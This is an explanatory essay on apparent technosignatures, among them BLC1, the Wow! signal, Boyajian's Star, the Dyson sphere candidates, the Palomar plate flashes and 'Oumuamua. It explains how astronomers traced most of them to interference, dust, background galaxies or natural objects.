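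Next they considered moving human transmitters. A car or aircraft fast enough to produce the frequency drift would have moved out of range too soon, and a slower one would have produced too little drift. Satellites and the space probes above the horizon didn't fit either. The drift was, however, about what a planet's motion around Proxima Centauri could produce.

Sheikh and colleagues then observed the star again, though someone arguing by elimination might already have settled on aliens. They observed on three days in November 2020 and for 12 hours a day from 29 April to 3 May 2021, repeating the original pattern of pointings at the same local times in the second set. They found nothing near BLC1's frequency. This didn't show where the signal had come from, because either an alien transmitter or a faulty device on Earth could have stopped transmitting.

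The decisive step was to look for similar signals at other frequencies. If one drifting device produces several tones, they should drift in proportion to their frequencies. Sheikh and colleagues found 111 other tones that appeared at the same time as BLC1 and drifted in proportion to it. The software had already rejected all of them as interference because they also appeared when the telescope pointed away from the star. When the team plotted how the tones drifted over the following hours, 36 had almost exactly the same shape as BLC1. Another 27 were mirror images, drifting down as BLC1 drifted up.

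The mirror images suggest how the tones arose. When two radio signals meet in electronics that do not respond evenly, they produce new tones at the sums and differences of multiples of their frequencies, an effect called intermodulation. Suppose that one signal has a steady frequency F and the other a drifting frequency d. The mixture can include tones at

F + d and F − d

When d rises, the first tone rises and the second falls by the same amount.

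The gaps between the tones also suggested an electronic source. Many were multiples of clock frequencies common in digital devices, such as 15 megahertz. BLC1 and three of its lookalikes, near 712, 856 and 1,062 megahertz, were separated by whole multiples of 2.000004 megahertz. Two other sets of lookalikes had the same spacing, including the slight error in the clock. Sheikh and colleagues also found five fainter versions of BLC1 on other days, including one from four days earlier, when the telescope was observing a different target. Three of the five clearly appeared when the telescope was pointed away from its target.

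BLC1 seemed to come from the star because its strength happened to rise and fall in step with the telescope's pointings. The software searched millions of tones, including perhaps hundreds of these mixtures, whose strengths varied in different ways, and it was built to keep any that matched this pattern. That made a chance match more likely to turn up, though it would be a remarkable coincidence in a tone chosen at random.

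Sheikh and colleagues never found the device that produced BLC1, though they think that untangling the original signals might still be possible. They could still conclude that BLC1 was interference because they had positive evidence that it belonged to a family of tones from Earth. Their analysis was published about two and a half years after the original observation. A second telescope observing at the same time might have settled the question that night. They note that the MeerKAT telescope in South Africa can observe Proxima Centauri at the same time as Parkes for about four and a half hours, and interference near Parkes would not reach MeerKAT.

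### The signal from K2-155

The tone that made headlines in the autumn of 2026 had passed a similar test. FAST's receiver has 19 beams, so the telescope can watch a star with the central beam and nearby patches of sky with the other 18 at the same time, instead of turning away from the star. *A Wavelet-Integrated Search Pipeline for Narrowband Technosignatures in FAST Observations* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used machine learning to search recordings that FAST had made in 2021. The software produced 139,127 detections, of which 803 survived the comparison between beams. The team inspected these by eye and kept two, one of which was a tone that other researchers had already identified as interference.

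The other was the tone from the direction of K2-155, at 1,148.4167 megahertz. It appeared only in the central beam and drifted downwards by 0.038 hertz per second, a plausible rate for a transmitter on a planet. But the receiver measures radio waves in two directions at right angles, and the tone was strong in one and absent in the other. A distant signal would have to be lined up with the receiver to appear in only one channel, whereas interference can easily affect just one.

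FAST had observed three other stars on the same day. In all three recordings, Li and colleagues found faint tones close to the same frequency, mainly in the same one of the two directions. The match is weaker than it was for BLC1, because one of these tones hardly drifted and another was about 20 kilohertz away. They also searched for related signals and found 201 detections with a similar drift. Many were spaced at multiples of about 12.3 kilohertz, but the K2-155 tone didn't fit that pattern. They compared the tone with aircraft beacons, satellites and military radio and found no convincing match.

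They concluded that a human or instrumental origin was more plausible than an alien one, and called the tone a "low-priority technosignature candidate". Their paper was available by May, months before the headlines. The evidence for interference is good but less complete than for BLC1, and nobody has identified the source. Li, Tao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dual-Backend Multibeam Position Switching Targeted SETI Observations toward Nearby Active Planet-hosting Systems* that differences in sensitivity between beams can make it hard to tell a candidate from interference by comparing them. They recommend switching the telescope's position as well.

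Automated searches can make this problem worse. *Missed Detections and False Alarms in a CNN Technosignature Detector* (Cowing, 2026) describes a study in which Omer Imran added 15,000 simulated signals to real telescope data. The detector he tested flagged one type of interference 63 per cent of the time. It also could not determine whether a signal came from the target star, because it used only observations pointed at the star.

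### The Wow! signal

Researchers could not investigate the Wow! signal in the same way, because Big Ear had recorded so little. Every 12 seconds, the computer printed one character for each channel to show how far the signal stood above the noise. It used digits up to 9 and then letters, starting with A for 10. It printed the Wow! signal as 6EQUJ5, meaning the signal rose from 6 to 30 times the usual variation in the noise and fell back to 5. The signal from a fixed source would rise and fall this way as the telescope swept past it.

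Big Ear had two beams side by side, and a steady source would have appeared in both, about three minutes apart, but the signal appeared in only one. Either the source started or stopped transmitting in between, or it was not fixed in the sky.

The channels were 10 kilohertz wide, more than 2,500 times the upper limit on the width of BLC1. We therefore know only that the signal was narrower than 10 kilohertz. Hydrogen gas at about 100 degrees above absolute zero, a common temperature for cold clouds between the stars, emits a line roughly that wide. The signal may have been much narrower, but the data on its width don't rule out a natural source.

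Astronomers searched for a repeat with Big Ear and other instruments. Robert Gray, an independent researcher, looked with several telescopes, including the Very Large Array in New Mexico in 1995 and 1996. He and Simon Ellingsen later used a telescope in Tasmania to follow the position for about 14 hours at a time, long enough to catch a signal that repeated within that time. In 2022 Breakthrough Listen observed a Sun-like star in the area with two telescopes. None of these searches found the signal.

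In 2024 Abel Méndez and colleagues suggested a natural cause for the Wow! signal, which was detected in 1977. In observations made at the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico in 2020, they had found similar but much weaker narrowband signals from small, cold clouds of hydrogen. They proposed that a flare from an object such as a magnetar had made one such cloud brighten suddenly. Astronomers have observed these clouds emitting at about the right frequency, but nobody has seen one brighten so much, and the explanation requires a rare alignment of flare, cloud and Earth.

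The following year, the same group published a reanalysis of Big Ear's old records. They estimated that the signal had exceeded 250 janskys (a unit of radio brightness), compared with earlier figures of 54 and 212. They also revised its frequency to about 1,420.73 megahertz, which would fit a cloud moving towards us. They argued that their results made interference less likely and a natural source in space more likely. Nobody has yet proved that a cloud was responsible.

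An unresolved case like this is a good reason to look at that part of the sky again and to test the explanations that make predictions. If Méndez and colleagues are right, for instance, another cloud may one day flare in the same way. The failure to find a repeat is evidence against a transmitter that is always on, but it is equally evidence against a steady natural source. A rare natural event, a brief alien transmission and a one-off case of interference all remain possible, and the lack of a repeat gives no reason to favor the alien explanation.

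Astronomers have explained most of the other candidates, but that doesn't make the Wow! signal better evidence for aliens, because they had far less data on it. Sheikh and colleagues identified BLC1 by comparing it with tones spread over hundreds of megahertz, whereas Big Ear recorded only half a megahertz. If Parkes had recorded only that much, BLC1 would probably still be unexplained. Nobody has been able to collect more data on the 1977 signal, so the 49 years it has gone unexplained add nothing to the case for aliens.

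## What became of planets, stars and sky images that looked engineered?

Astronomers cannot record the Wow! signal again, but they can observe a planet or star again with better instruments. In several cases where something in the sky looked engineered, later observations revealed a mistake or a more ordinary cause.

### The canals of Mars

In 1877 the Italian astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli reported a network of fine lines on Mars and called them *canali*, which can mean "channels" or "canals". The American Percival Lowell founded an observatory in Arizona in 1894, largely to study them. He mapped hundreds of lines and argued that they were too straight and met at too many common points to be natural. He concluded that Martians had dug them to carry water from the polar caps to the deserts.

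Lowell's mistake was to assume that the lines on Mars were real. His conclusion would have been reasonable if a network of straight lines had covered the planet. But astronomers at the time drew Mars by eye, in the brief moments when the air was steady, and the lines were at the limit of what they could see. In 1903 Walter Maunder and J. E. Evans reported an experiment in which schoolboys at Greenwich copied pictures of Mars from different distances. The pictures had no canals, but boys at a middling distance often drew them because they ran small, faint markings together into lines.

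Maunder and Evans were estimating what Kipping and Wright call the confounding positive probability, which is how often an observer reports lines when there are none. In 1909 Eugène Antoniadi looked at Mars through a much larger telescope near Paris and saw irregular patches where others had drawn canals. In 1965 the Mariner 4 spacecraft photographed craters and no canals.

### Boyajian's Star

NASA's Kepler space telescope monitored more than 150,000 stars between 2009 and 2013 for the small, regular dips in brightness that planets cause when they pass in front of their stars. Volunteers who searched the data by eye noticed that the star KIC 8462852 had irregularly shaped dips that lasted from days to weeks and came at irregular intervals. One dip in 2011 reduced its light by about 15 per cent, and another in 2013 by about 22 per cent. Astronomers now call it Boyajian's Star, after Tabetha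 Boyajian, who led the first study.

An opaque disc of radius r in front of a star of radius R blocks a fraction of the light equal to

(r / R)²

Boyajian's Star is about 1.6 times as wide as the Sun, so a planet the size of Jupiter would block about 0.4 per cent of its light. To block 22 per cent, a disc would have to be 0.47 times as wide as the star, or about seven times as wide as Jupiter, and no planet is that large. Young stars often have thick discs of dust that can cause deep dips, but this star did not appear to be young and gave off no extra infrared light from warm dust. Boyajian and her colleagues thought a swarm of comet fragments was the best explanation they had.

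The idea that Kepler might find something artificial predated the discovery. Wright and colleagues had discussed the astronomer Luc Arnold's 2005 suggestion that aliens might put planet-sized shields or louvres in orbit as beacons, because these would cause dips in starlight with shapes no planet could produce. They noted that Kepler had already found one star whose dips varied in depth by a factor of at least six. Its discoverers attributed the dips to a small, evaporating planet.

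In an October 2015 article in *The Atlantic*, Jason Wright said that aliens should be "the very last hypothesis you consider", but that what he saw in the data on Boyajian's Star looked like something an alien civilisation might build. Much of the coverage that followed left out his caution, and the "alien megastructure" became famous. Wright, who had proposed the hypothesis, wanted to test it by looking for radio signals. The Allen Telescope Array in California searched that month and found none.

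In 2016 Bradley Schaefer reported that old photographic plates showed the star fading by around 15 per cent over a century, but other astronomers disputed this. Benjamin Montet and Joshua Simon then found in Kepler's images that it had faded by about 3 per cent in four years. Comets could not easily explain such slow fading.

Later that year Wright and Steinn Sigurdsson compared the proposed explanations, including a cloud at the edge of the Solar System, clumps in the gas between the stars, a dark object with a large disc passing between us and the star, material in orbit around the star, and changes in the star itself. They thought the interstellar clumps and the passing disc were the most plausible natural explanations, partly because neither would be warm enough to show up in the infrared. The lack of infrared light also counted against a swarm of alien machines all round the star. If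 the swarm blocked a fifth of the star's light, it would have to give off a fifth of the star's power as heat, which astronomers had not found. An alien structure that happened to lie in our line of sight could be much smaller and would give off much less heat.

To settle the question, astronomers had to observe a dip in several colours as it happened, because a solid object blocks all colours equally, while dust grains smaller than the wavelength of light block more blue light than red. More than 1,700 people donated online to fund regular observations, and between May and the end of 2017 the star dimmed four times, by 1 to 2.5 per cent. In January 2018 Boyajian and colleagues reported that the dips were about twice as deep in blue light as in the near infrared, so the material passing in front of the star was mostly fine dust.

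Kepler recorded all colours together, so nobody knows whether the much deeper dips of 2011 and 2013 had the same colours. Nobody has found the source of the dust. If the dust is close to the star, starlight would soon blow such small grains away, so something must keep making more, perhaps comets or a moon or planet that is breaking up. Astronomers also don't know whether the same process causes the dips and the slow fade.

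The remaining gaps in the explanation give little support to the megastructure hypothesis. Before 2018, someone who suspected a solid structure could have predicted that the dips would be equally deep in every colour, and they were not. One could still propose that alien machines raise dust, but a hypothesis that fits either result gains no support from the one observed. The star is still a SETI target, and Lacki and colleagues mention it among objects that someone has suggested might be artificial.

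### How to look for a Dyson sphere

Another way to search for large structures is to look for their heat. Freeman Dyson did not picture the sphere now named after him as a rigid shell, which would probably be impossible to build. A swarm of separate collectors could do the same job. The swarm might be unfinished, letting some starlight escape through the gaps.

Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos*, looked for such partial spheres. They described each one by its temperature and by the fraction of the star's light that it catches, which they called γ. If the star's power is L, then

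- the starlight that still gets out is (1 − γ) × L
- the heat that the sphere gives off is γ × L

A star with γ = 0.16 would therefore look 16 per cent dimmer than it should, and the sphere would emit the missing energy as infrared light. At 178 kelvin, the sphere would shine most strongly at a wavelength of about 16 micrometres, roughly twenty times the peak wavelength of a red dwarf's light.

Suazo and colleagues point out that these equations also describe a thin cloud of dust around a star. A star that fits a Dyson sphere model therefore fits a dust model equally well. Suazo and colleagues wrote that it is essentially impossible to prove a Dyson sphere exists from brightness measurements alone.

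They began with about 5 million stars within about 1,000 light years. The infrared data came from WISE, a NASA satellite that mapped the whole sky. They then applied a series of filters:

| Filter | Stars left |
|---|---|
| In all three star catalogues, within about 1,000 light years | about 5 million |
| Detected by WISE at both 12 and 22 micrometres | about 320,000 |
| Brightness close to that of a Dyson sphere model | 11,243 |
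| Not in a glowing cloud of gas and dust, according to a neural network | 5,732 |
| No sign of youth, unreliable distance or extended shape | 5,137 |
| Clear signal at both infrared wavelengths | 368 |
| No problem visible in the images | 7 |

All seven remaining candidates, labelled A to G, were red dwarfs, the smallest and most common kind of star. Suazo and colleagues considered several natural explanations for the heat. Young stars have warm dust, but they usually flicker, and these stars did not. Collisions between planets can also leave a lot of warm dust, but nobody had seen such extreme discs around red dwarfs. The team concluded that no natural explanation clearly accounted for the heat, but that it was "definitely premature" to attribute it to Dyson spheres.

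### The galaxies behind the stars

Suazo and colleagues had assumed that the infrared light came from the stars. But at 22 micrometres, WISE cannot separate two objects less than about 12 arcseconds (1/300 of a degree) apart, so infrared light from a distant galaxy almost directly behind a star would look like heat from the star itself. In the last filter, they had rejected 328 of the 368 stars because their images showed a blend with another source. With so many visible blends, it was likely that there were hidden ones too.

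They did estimate how many hidden ones to expect. Galaxies of the right infrared colours are common enough that one would lie within 3.25 arcseconds of a star in about 1.1 cases in 100,000. They applied this rate to the roughly 200,000 stars with clear infrared detections, which gave

200,000 × 0.000011 ≈ 2

That left about five candidates without an explanation.

Within weeks, Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2024), in *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates*, reported radio sources within about 5 arcseconds of candidates A, B and G. Red dwarfs very rarely give off steady radio waves, but galaxies with active black holes often do. Ren and colleagues proposed that a hot dust-obscured galaxy, or "hot DOG", lay behind each of the seven candidates. Dust in such a galaxy hides most of its visible light, and the black hole heats the dust until it glows in the infrared.

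They then tested this on candidate G with networks of radio telescopes that resolve much finer detail than WISE. Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2025), in *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos*, found that the radio source was an active galaxy more than 5 arcseconds from the star, and detected nothing at the star. In the WISE images, the shorter-wavelength light was centred on the star and the longer-wavelength light on the galaxy, so the heat that had made G a candidate came from the galaxy.

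One confirmed case did not show that the other six had the same cause. Astronomers had counted only about one known hot DOG for every 31 square degrees of sky, and at that density chance should have produced fewer than one of the seven alignments. The proposal therefore required a population of fainter galaxies that nobody had counted.

Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, used the James Webb Space Telescope to observe candidates D and E, neither of which had a radio source. Any Dyson sphere of the right temperature would have been so close to its star that even Webb would have seen a single point. Instead, Webb showed a second object about 1 arcsecond from each star. Spectra showed that these objects were galaxies billions of light years behind the stars, one at redshift 0.9 and the other at 0.4. Star D contributed only about 2 per cent of the light at 15 micrometres.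 The galaxy behind D looks like a hot dust-obscured galaxy (hot DOG), while the one behind E is probably forming stars rapidly.

The Webb study, which shares four of the 2024 search's eight authors, explains why the estimate of two was too low. The estimate assumed that the 200,000 stars with infrared detections were themselves bright in the infrared, but some may have been detected only because a galaxy behind them raised their measured brightness above the limit. Applying the same rate to all 5 million stars gives about 60 contaminated stars. That is too high, because other filters would have removed many of them, but it shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of sample.

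At about the same time, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, searched existing images for galaxies hidden behind the other original candidates and three newer ones, H, I and J. The evidence for a background galaxy was strong for B and C, suggestive for A, and ambiguous for H and J. They found no clear sign of one behind D, E, F or I.

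Webb found galaxies behind D and E even though archive images had shown no contaminant, so a clean archive image is weak evidence that a candidate has none. Archive images of candidates F and I also show no contaminant, and the Webb programme does not include them. They remain unexplained, but a hidden galaxy is the most likely explanation, because astronomers have found one behind every candidate they have examined with a sharp enough instrument.

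### The Ĝ survey

The Ĝ survey (pronounced "G-hat", for "Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies") had searched for waste heat on a much larger scale a decade earlier. Wright's group reasoned that a civilisation able to travel between stars might spread through a whole galaxy and use much of its starlight. In 2015 Roger Griffith and colleagues published a search of about 100,000 galaxies in the WISE data.

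Griffith and colleagues listed the 563 reddest sources and looked at each one. None of the galaxies turned more than 85 per cent of its starlight into infrared light, and only 50 had an infrared output consistent with turning more than half of it. One of the 50 was Arp 220, a well-known pair of merging galaxies in which dust surrounds large numbers of new stars. The team thought that most of the little-studied objects were also galaxies full of new stars, and recommended that other astronomers study five objects that were new to science.

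Their main result was an upper limit, which does not depend on knowing what causes the heat. If all of a galaxy's infrared light came from alien machines, they would be using at most the corresponding share of its starlight. If some of the light comes from dust, they are using less, so an undiscovered natural process could only lower the limit. A candidate is much less certain, because its status depends on the searchers having thought of every other source of heat.

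Michael Garrett then tested the Ĝ survey's extreme galaxies by comparing their infrared and radio brightness. Galaxies that form stars quickly are bright in both, in a fairly fixed proportion. Waste heat from alien technology would add infrared light without adding radio waves. Most of the galaxies he examined had the usual proportion, so their infrared light probably came from star formation.

Project Hephaistos also began with upper limits. Its first paper, in 2022, concluded that at most about 1 star in 100,000 could have a partial Dyson sphere of the most easily detected kinds. That limit has held up, unlike the seven candidates, which attracted far more attention.

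### Flashes on the Palomar plates

Between 1949 and 1958, astronomers at Palomar Observatory in California photographed most of the northern sky on glass plates. Some plates show star-like dots that do not appear on any other image. Beatriz Villarroel, an astronomer at Nordita in Stockholm, leads VASCO, a project that compares these plates with modern surveys. *Storm-Driven Suppression and Post-Storm Enhancement of Photographic Plate Transient Detections* (2026) counts 107,875 candidate flashes in VASCO's catalogue, all from before the launch of Sputnik 1 in October 1957. On one plate from 12 April 1950, nine dots appear together in a small patch of sky. On 19 July 1952, three bright dots vanished within 50 minutes, and a very large telescope has since found nothing at their positions.

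Two papers in 2025 linked the dots to possible technology. In the first, Villarroel and colleagues looked for several flashes in a line on one plate, which a tumbling, mirror-like object in orbit might produce. Their best alignment had a significance of 3.9 standard deviations, although a search through so many dots will produce some striking lines by chance. They also tested whether the flashes avoid the Earth's shadow, where an object cannot reflect sunlight but a plate flaw can still appear. They found far fewer flashes than expected where the shadow would fall at the height of geosynchronous satellites, about 36,000 kilometres up. The shortfall had a significance of 22 standard deviations when they compared it with a whole hemisphere of sky, and 7.6 when they allowed for where the telescope had pointed.

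In the second paper, Stephen Bruehl and Villarroel reported that flashes were 45 per cent more likely on dates within a day of a nuclear weapons test. They also found slightly more flashes on dates with more UFO reports.

The plates were taken before humans had launched any satellites, so if the flashes were glints from manufactured objects in orbit, humans did not make those objects. That inference is sound, but it requires the dots to be real flashes, the flashes to be sunlight reflected near the Earth, and the reflecting objects to be manufactured.

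Critics have mostly disputed the first of these premises. Dust, hairs, faulty emulsion, chemical problems and scanning errors can all leave dots on a digitised plate. Nigel Hambly and Adam Blair found in 2024 that the nine dots of 1950 were narrower and rounder than star images, and attributed them to flaws in the emulsion. Villarroel, Solano and Marcy (2025), in *On the Image Profiles of Transients in the Palomar Sky Survey*, replied that a flash lasting less than a second should also look sharper than a star, because the air and the telescope's tracking blur a star's image during a long exposure. If they are right, emulsion flaws and brief flashes would both leave sharp, round dots, so the shape does not favour either explanation.

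In a broader critique published in 2026, Wesley Watters and colleagues argued that the link with nuclear tests came from a chance overlap between Palomar's observing nights and the testing schedule. *A Response to paper Critical Evaluation of Studies Alleging Evidence for Technosignatures* (2026) reports that the number of flashes per night is still higher around tests when the analysis includes only nights with observations. That deals with the simplest version of the objection, but the number of flaws can also change from night to night, for example with the batch of plates. The link with UFO reports is weak in any case, with a correlation coefficient of 0.13, so it accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation between nights.

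The shadow test is more informative, because plate flaws should not avoid the Earth's shadow. *Independent Replication of Nuclear Test-Transient Correlations and Earth Shadow Deficit* (2026) found 0.46 per cent of flashes in the shadow, compared with an expected 1.4 per cent or so. It used plates from the same survey, so any bias in how the flashes were spread across the plates could affect both results.

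Even taken at face value, the figures imply that many of the dots are not reflections. If all of them were sunlight reflected at that height, none should be in the shadow. If a fraction f of them are flaws spread evenly over the plates, then

f × 1.4 per cent = 0.46 per cent

so f is about one third. A catalogue of 107,875 candidates would then contain about 35,000 flaws.

The best evidence that some of the dots are real comes from their shape near the edge of a telescope's view, where many telescopes smear a point of light into a small comet-like shape, a distortion called coma. Busko (2026), in *Fast Astronomical Transients in Archival Photographic Plates*, published in October, found that the dots show the same distortion, which a flaw in a plate would not naturally reproduce. Busko concludes that this supports explanations that don't rely on instrumental effects, but does not establish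 where the light came from. The paper's June version says the work used plates from outside the Palomar survey. The finding is therefore a good reason to think that such flashes occur, but it does not show how many of Palomar's dots are genuine.

In August, *Microscopy assessment of two multiple-transient candidates* (2026) examined two groups of dots under a microscope to see whether a flash can be told from a flaw by looking at the plate itself. The researchers said they were not trying to settle what the flashes were.

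Critics who come to accept that the flashes are real can still dispute the next two premises. *Storm-Driven Suppression and Post-Storm Enhancement* reports that the number of flashes falls during magnetic storms and rises afterwards, and suggests that clouds of electrically charged dust high above the Earth might cause the flashes. This explanation is tentative, but nobody had to consider it while the only options seemed to be plate flaws and satellites.

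Astronomers can also test the alien hypothesis without the old plates. An object in geosynchronous orbit can stay there for millions of years. If reflective objects were in that orbit in 1950, most should still be there, flashing among the satellites people have launched since.

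## Were 'Oumuamua and 3I/ATLAS good candidates for alien craft?

Astronomers know of three objects that have entered the Solar System from interstellar space, and two have led to claims of alien technology, advocated mainly by Avi Loeb. The first object, 'Oumuamua, still has no agreed explanation, while the third, 3I/ATLAS, turned out to be a comet.

### What astronomers measured in 2017

Robert Weryk found 'Oumuamua on 19 October 2017 in images from Pan-STARRS. It was moving too fast for the Sun's gravity to hold it, so it must have come from outside the Solar System. It had already passed both the Sun and the Earth, and within a month it was a hundred times fainter. The Hubble Space Telescope made the last observation on 2 January 2018. Even the best images show only a point of light.

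*The Natural History of 'Oumuamua* ('Oumuamua ISSI Team, 2019) is a review of the measurements by 14 astronomers working through the International Space Science Institute. The object was roughly 100 metres across and tumbled with a main rotation period of about eight hours. Its brightness changed more than tenfold as it tumbled, and only a handful of known asteroids vary that much. If its shape caused the changes, its longest side was at least six times its shortest, making it roughly cigar-shaped or pancake-shaped.

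As it left, it also slowed down slightly less than it should have under gravity alone, as if something were pushing it away from the Sun. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, the extra acceleration was 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ metres per second squared, about 1/1,200 of the Sun's pull, and it weakened with the square of the distance.

Comets often get such a push, because the Sun heats their ice and the escaping gas acts like a weak rocket. For this to explain 'Oumuamua's acceleration, the object would have had to lose about a kilogram of material every second. Astronomers could have detected as little as 2 grams of fine dust a second, but they found none. They also found no carbon monoxide, carbon dioxide or cyanide. Their search for water was much less sensitive and would have missed even 30 times the necessary amount.

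Finally, Pan-STARRS found the object sooner than astronomers expected. If the discovery was not unusually lucky, there is about one such object in every ten cubic astronomical units (an astronomical unit, or au, is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). That makes about 10,000 of them inside the orbit of Neptune at any time, at least a hundred times more than an earlier estimate that Loeb helped make.

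### The light sail

In 2018 Marco Micheli and colleagues, who had discovered the acceleration, attributed it to escaping gas. Bialy and Loeb (2018), in *Could Solar Radiation Pressure Explain 'Oumuamua's Peculiar Acceleration?*, proposed sunlight instead. The pressure of sunlight also weakens with the square of the distance. At 1 au, sunlight presses on a dark surface with a force of 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ newtons per square metre. Force is mass times acceleration, so the mass behind each square metre must have been

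4.5 × 10⁻⁶ / 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 0.9 kilograms

or up to twice that for a mirror. A sheet that light would be 0.3 to 0.9 millimetres thick, depending on what it was made of. Bialy and Loeb calculated that such a sheet could cross thousands of light years without falling apart. They concluded that if sunlight was responsible, the object belonged to a new class of thin things, which either an unknown natural process or an alien civilisation had made.

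By 2021 Loeb was less even-handed. In *On the Possibility of an Artificial Origin for 'Oumuamua* (Loeb, 2021), he wrote that nature does not make thin objects. He pointed to 2020 SO, the stray rocket booster, which sunlight could push because its walls were thin, although nobody had designed it as a sail. He wrote that we know who made 2020 SO, and that the question is who made 'Oumuamua.

The comparison supports part of his case because it shows that astronomers can pick out a thin, hollow object by its motion alone. But the motion was only the first clue that 2020 SO was artificial. Astronomers confirmed this by tracing its orbit back to a 1966 launch and matching its spectrum with that of a similar rocket stage. They had no such evidence for 'Oumuamua.

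The tumbling is also a problem for the sail hypothesis. The ISSI team objected that a sail has to keep facing the Sun to get the measured push, but has to keep turning relative to the Earth to vary so much in brightness. A tumbling sheet would still get some push on average. However, *Observable tests for the light-sail scenario of interstellar objects* (2022) found that part of the push would be sideways, and that the sheet would sometimes turn edge-on and vanish from view. Loeb replies that a sheet seen at a random angle usually shows some width, so even a paper-thin one could vary tenfold in brightness. That requires the sheet never to have turned quite edge-on while astronomers were watching. So a sail is possible, but the light curve doesn't favour it.

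'Oumuamua was also slow for an interstellar craft. It approached the Solar System at 26 kilometres a second, and at that speed it would take almost 50,000 years to reach the nearest star. *'Oumuamua as a light sail* (2021) argues that people who think of such an object as an interstellar craft overestimate how fast starlight can push it. Even ignoring the star's gravity, a sheet with 'Oumuamua's acceleration that started 1 au from a star like the Sun would reach only about 1.2 kilometres a second. A powerful laser could push a sail much faster, but *'Oumuamua is not Artificial* (2021) points out that engineers expect laser-driven sails to travel at about a fifth of the speed of light, more than 2,000 times as fast as 'Oumuamua.

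Bialy and Loeb offered two versions of the alien hypothesis, but each has difficulties that the other avoids, so a defender can't answer every objection by switching between them. In the first, 'Oumuamua is a piece of debris drifting among the stars, which explains why it was slow, tumbling and silent at radio frequencies. But if Pan-STARRS found it by chance, there must be about 10¹⁵ similar pieces for every star. By Bialy and Loeb's figures, each piece would weigh about 7 tonnes if it reflected a tenth of the light that hit it, so the pieces would together weigh about a ten-thousandth as much as the Moon for every star in our neighbourhood. In the second version, aliens sent a working probe to us on purpose, so there needn't be many of them, but the slow speed, tumbling and silence would again need explaining.

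### One in a trillion

Loeb's best-known argument is that a natural 'Oumuamua would be a one-in-a-trillion object. *Arguing About Extraterrestrial Intelligence* quotes the calculation from his 2021 book, *Extraterrestrial*. Shape, rotation and brightness make a comet like this one in a million. Perhaps one comet in a thousand keeps a steady spin while it gives off gas, and the lack of sudden jerks in its motion is another one-in-a-thousand coincidence. Multiplied together, these give

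1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,000,000

In a 2021 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Avi Loeb on 'Oumuamua, Aliens, Space Archeology, Great Filters, and Superstructures*, Loeb reached the same figure differently, by giving each of six anomalies a probability of 1 per cent. Since different inputs gave the same answer, the figure is probably best read as "very unlikely".

Multiplying probabilities is correct only if the events are independent. A steady spin and a smooth motion are not independent, because gas escaping evenly from the whole surface would explain both. Gas usually escapes from a comet in a few narrow jets, which twist it and make it lurch. Counting the two coincidences as one raises the probability a thousandfold, to one in a billion. The lack of visible gas and dust may also have one cause, such as an unusual kind of ice.

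Loeb also chose the anomalies after he had seen the object. Every possible hand of 13 cards at bridge has a probability of one in 635 billion, so being dealt an improbable hand is not evidence of cheating. A fairer question is how often an ordinary object would look at least as strange overall. Suppose that six features are independent and each really has a 1 per cent chance. Many other combinations would be equally strange, such as two features at one in a million and four unremarkable ones. Fisher's method, a standard way of combining such probabilities, allows for these combinations and gives about one in 6 million.

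Even that assumes that someone picked the six features in advance. Loeb's list leaves out ordinary features, such as the reddish colour that 'Oumuamua shares with many comets and asteroids. It also includes 'Oumuamua's motion, which may not be strange. 'Oumuamua was almost at rest compared with the average motion of nearby stars, which is true of only about one star in 500. But the Sun's gravity draws in slow objects more effectively than fast ones, so astronomers are more likely to see slow ones. The ISSI team found that 'Oumuamua's orbit was close in shape to what other astronomers had predicted for detectable interstellar objects eight months before anyone found one.

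The biggest gap in Loeb's calculation is that he never worked out the same figure for an alien sail. If a tumbling sail, only a tenfold change in brightness, a slow speed and radio silence each get a probability of 1 per cent, the combined probability for a working probe is one in 100 million, even before accounting for how likely aliens are to have sent one. These percentages are no better than Loeb's, but they show that any hypothesis looks improbable if you multiply the probabilities of its awkward features. *Constraints on the Occurrence of 'Oumuamua-Like Objects* (Levine et al., 2021) estimated how common several kinds of natural object would have to be. It gave no estimate for artificial ones, because nobody knows how many there are.

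An interviewer asked Loeb for the probability that 'Oumuamua was alien. He replied that we should proceed without a Bayesian prior, since nobody can assign a likelihood to something never seen before. But he also said that an alien origin was at least as likely as a nitrogen iceberg, a hydrogen iceberg or a ball of dust, a comparison that requires the estimate he had declined to give. Astronomy's *'Oumuamua and the search for life in the universe* (2021) similarly criticises his book for calling an alien civilisation "the simplest explanation" of the object's peculiarities when nobody knows how common alien life is.

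### The natural explanations

Loeb's critics had to explain what pushed 'Oumuamua without leaving a visible trace. The ISSI team thought ordinary cometary gas might be enough, if most of it was water. The object would have needed at least 15 times less cyanide than a typical comet, but astronomers know of one comet with 25 times less and another with 72 times less. Its dust could have come off in large grains, which the telescopes would have missed. Loeb, citing work by the astronomer Roman Rafikov, replied that jets strong enough to provide the push would have changed the object's spin. Another group has shown that the spin need not change if the jet always comes from the side facing the Sun.

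Other astronomers proposed stranger objects. One was a clump of dust so loose that sunlight could push it, but it would have to be a hundred times less dense than air, and Loeb doubted that it would survive the Sun's heat. Seligman and Laughlin (2020), in *Evidence that 1I/2017 U1 ('Oumuamua) was composed of molecular hydrogen ice*, proposed frozen hydrogen, which evaporates easily into a gas the telescopes could not have seen. A lump of it also becomes more elongated as it wears away. Thiem Hoang and Loeb answered that starlight would have destroyed such an object long before it reached the solar system.

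Nitrogen ice was the next candidate. *1I/'Oumuamua as an N2 ice fragment of an exo-Pluto surface* (Jackson and Desch, 2021) calculated how different ices would behave and found that nitrogen fitted 'Oumuamua's size, its acceleration and the lack of detected gas. Pluto's surface is largely nitrogen ice, so the material exists. *1I/'Oumuamua as an N2 ice fragment of an exo-pluto surface II* (Desch and Jackson, 2021) estimated that collisions in the young Solar System knocked about 10¹⁴ fragments off objects like Pluto and into interstellar space, about half of them nitrogen ice.

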